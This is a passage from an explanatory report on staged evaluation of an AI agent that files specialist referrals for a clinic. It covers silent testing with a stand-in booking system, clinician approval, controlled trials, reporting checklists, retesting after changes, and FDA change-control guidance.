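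The agent therefore needs a stand-in for the booking system that accepts requests in the same format, applies the same checks and returns a confirmation number, but sends nothing to the hospital. The agent can then continue to its later steps, such as confirming that the request went through and drafting a message to the patient, though the messaging system needs a stand-in too.

A stand-in that accepts everything would make the agent look better than it is. If the real system rejects 4% of the agent's requests because a required field is empty, the silent test would count them as filed. The clinic should have the stand-in return some of the real system's error messages during the test.

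Staff also keep making their own referrals during the test. If the agent reads the live record an hour after the clinician's decision, it may find the completed referral and copy it, or conclude that nothing is left to do. Running the agent on a snapshot of the record from the moment of the decision avoids this.

No stand-in can fully imitate the people at the hospital, because their replies depend on what the agent writes. A heart specialist, for example, might return a request two days later and ask for an electrocardiogram. The clinic can script some typical replies from past cases, but it will learn how the agent handles real replies only after the agent starts filing real requests.

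At 20 referrals a week, 300 silent cases would take 15 weeks. Silent trials of agents lack formal guidance, as do silent trials of prediction models. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) describes the lack of local evidence on how well a system performs as a major gap in knowledge. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends silent tests for high-risk uses, followed by a limited launch with stopping criteria set in advance.

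### Let the agent act with approval

The agent can now prepare real requests, which a clinician reads before anything goes to the hospital. As with a sepsis alert, the clinic needs to measure whether people respond to the output, how quickly they respond and whether they notice errors. The approval screen should show every field of the request as well as the letter. Otherwise a clinician might approve a letter that calls the case urgent without seeing that the form marks it as routine.

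The approval rate may not be a reliable measure of quality. Unell and colleagues studied what user feedback can reveal at an academic medical centre that had built a language model into its patient records. Staff could ask questions about a patient and click thumbs up or thumbs down on the answer. The researchers trained a simple model to predict, before the answer was written, whether the user would reject it. They tested this model on 4.5 months of later feedback, retraining it every week.

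The classifier's AUROC was 0.719 (95% confidence interval 0.670 to 0.767). Most of its predictive power came from who was asking. A version that used only the user's profession, the department and the language model scored 0.715, while a version that used only the wording of the question scored 0.618. In cardiology, physicians rejected 9 of 10 answers and nurse practitioners rejected 1 of 40. The physicians who gave reasons complained of false or missing clinical details. Nurse practitioners may have needed less detail or asked easier questions.

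At this level of accuracy, the predictions have limited uses. At a strict threshold, the model flagged 25 of 427 answers, and users had rejected 22 of them. That precision might justify withholding a flagged answer, but those 22 were only 13% of all rejections. At the most lenient threshold, the model caught 167 of the 168 rejections but flagged 415 of the 427 answers (97%), so a warning based on it would be no more useful than a warning on every answer.

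The feedback was also sparse. Users rated only 1,196 (1.6%) of the 74,729 interactions between September 2025 and April 2026. They rejected about a third of the rated answers that the researchers analysed. The overall rejection rate would be about 0.5% if users were satisfied with every unrated answer, and about 99% if they were satisfied with none of them. Both extremes are implausible, but the range can't be narrowed from the ratings alone.

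Acceptance measures whether the person who rated an answer found it useful. It does not measure whether the answer was correct or what happened to the patient. A busy clinician may not notice a missing diagnosis, or may reject an accurate summary for being too long.

Requiring approval for every request ensures that no ratings are missing, but clinicians can still approve drafts with errors they haven't noticed. Suppose 5% of the agent's drafts contain an error and clinicians catch 80% of these. They approve 96% of drafts, and about 1% of the filed requests are wrong. After a few months, they trust the agent more and catch only 40% of errors. The approval rate rises to 98%, which looks like an improvement, but about 3% of the filed requests are now wrong.

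The clinic can detect this by having a second clinician check a random sample of approved requests without seeing the first clinician's decision. It can also plant errors in drafts for past cases and measure how many the reviewers find, at no risk to patients. If any request is filed for the wrong patient, the clinic should pause the launch until someone has found the cause.

### Compare outcomes with a control group

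None of these steps shows whether patients are better off. To find out, the clinic needs to compare them with patients whose referrals staff handle as before. As in trials of prediction models, the clinic can assign patients or clinicians at random, choose the main outcome in advance and count every patient in the group they were assigned to, including those the agent passed to a person.

A good main outcome would be whether the patient saw the right specialist within 60 days. This happens often enough that the trial could be fairly small. By the standard formula, detecting an increase from 60% to 70% takes about 350 patients per group, or about 530 with the Kenyan trial's allowance for patients who share a clinician. One clinic with 20 referrals a week would need about a year to enroll 530 per group, so several clinics would do better to run the trial together.

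An agent that books appointments can also take them away from the control group, which a risk score seldom does. If a specialist has 30 free appointments a month and the agent files requests faster than staff do, its patients may get them first. The trial would then show a large benefit even if the total number of patients seen had not changed. Researchers can avoid this by assigning whole areas with separate specialists to one group or the other, although this takes more clinics. They should also count the total number of completed appointments.

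### Report what was tested

Three reporting guidelines cover different parts of this procedure. They are checklists of what a study should disclose.

| Guideline | Published | Covers | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | 2024 | Building and validating prediction models, including those that use machine learning | 27 items |
| TRIPOD-LLM | 2025 | Studies of language models in healthcare | 19 main items, 50 sub-items |
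| DECIDE-AI | 2022 | Early use of AI decision support with real clinicians and patients | 17 items specific to AI, 10 general items |

TRIPOD+AI replaced the 2015 TRIPOD checklist. TRIPOD-LLM is a living document, designed to be updated as the technology changes. For the referral agent, TRIPOD-LLM best fits the replay and the silent test, and DECIDE-AI fits the period of supervised use. In 2026, the stages for heart-rhythm treatment listed at the start of this section still rely on DECIDE-AI, along with SPIRIT-AI for trial protocols and CONSORT-AI for trial results.

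The clinic should also report details that matter especially for agents: the tools and permissions, the number of runs per case, the limits on each run, and how the stand-in differed from the real booking system. For example, the checklist in *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) states who wrote the prompts, how and when the models ran, and what ended each session. It also discloses that physicians had not finished reviewing the scoring criteria. A complete checklist makes a study easier to judge, but it does not make the evidence strong.

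### Repeat the tests after each change

A hospital that refits a prediction model has to validate it again. The referral agent will probably change more often, because the provider releases new models, staff edit the prompt and the hospital updates its forms. Repeating every step each time would be impractical, so the clinic could match the tests to the change. A correction to the prompt might need only a replay, while a new model would need a replay and a few weeks of silent testing. Allowing the agent to file without approval would justify repeating the whole procedure.

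In each replay, the old and new versions should handle the same cases. Suppose the old version fails 15 of 300 cases and the new one fails 12. The new version looks slightly better, but it may have fixed 10 cases and broken 7 that used to work. Someone should read those 7 before the change goes live. The clinic also needs to add new cases regularly, because repeated adjustments will fit the agent to the old ones.

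The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for AI medical devices. Manufacturers can submit a predetermined change control plan containing the planned changes, the methods for developing and validating them, and an assessment of their effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). A manufacturer with an authorised plan can make the changes it covers without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Some other changes still require an application. The FDA issued the current version of the guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025, after a first final version in December 2024.

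RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports that most makers of AI devices do not use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). These plans may also suit language models poorly. A manufacturer can describe in advance how it will refit a sepsis model on new data, but it may know little about how the next version of another company's language model will behave. It could still commit in advance to the tests that the new version must pass.

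The FDA has not yet settled how to regulate devices that use generative AI. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper asking for comments on how to assess such devices before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper classifies risk by how independently a device acts and how serious an incorrect output would be. The Chamber, a business lobby, supports this approach but wants changes to the details. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the paper drew more than 500 comments, which gave widely differing advice. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027.

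It is unclear how these rules would apply to the referral agent, since some administrative software does not count as a medical device. If the agent does count as one, the proposed classification would rate it as riskier once it files requests without approval. A clinic that builds its own agent is in a different position from a company that sells one. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* describes a proposal by Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, for Congress to write separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. That proposal would not cover a small primary care clinic.
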